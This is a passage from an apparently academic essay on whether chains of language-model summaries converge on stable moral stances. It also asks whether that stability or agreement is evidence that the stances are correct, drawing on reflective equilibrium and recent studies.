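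Transmission chains create a problem for defenders of neutrality that balanced answers do not. Someone who asks a question and gets both sides still has their own opinion and can argue for it. But if a series of models summarizes that person's petition until the demand is gone, fewer distinct views remain in circulation, and the argument from pluralism now counts against the neutral endpoint. Fisher and colleagues propose, among other things, seeking neutrality through a variety of AI systems with different leanings. That can work while people choose among the systems, but a text that passes through all of them may end up reflecting a single weighted average of their leanings.

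### Stability and rightness

When chains from opposed starting points arrive at the same stance, their agreement is weak evidence that careful discussion would reach it. Agreement among many judges is good evidence if they judge independently, but the links in a chain of one model all have the same weights, so a hundred of them add little to the evidence from one. Agreement between different developers' models is only somewhat better evidence. *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* warns that it may come from norms that are common in the training data.

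The calculation of an endpoint does not depend on whether the stance is correct. Training that rewarded contempt for a minority could produce as stable an endpoint as training that rewarded respect. With a perfect attractor, which has a slope of zero, the chain ends in the same place however good the arguments in its first text were.

Some philosophers treat stability as a point in a moral view's favor. In Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium, a person adjusts general principles and particular judgments to each other until they fit. But stability counts there because the adjustments respond to reasons. Restatement by a model might also respond to reasons a little, since strong arguments survived better than weak ones in Ghafouri and Ferrara's chains. However, "strong" in that experiment meant persuasive, and persuasive arguments can be wrong.

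Keshmirian and colleagues face the same problem when they interpret why their groups were more accepting of harm. They regard the shift as defensible if it comes from impartiality, but as a risk if it comes from a general willingness to break norms. Either could raise the ratings by the same amount, so we can't tell from the level at which a group settles whether its judgment has improved.
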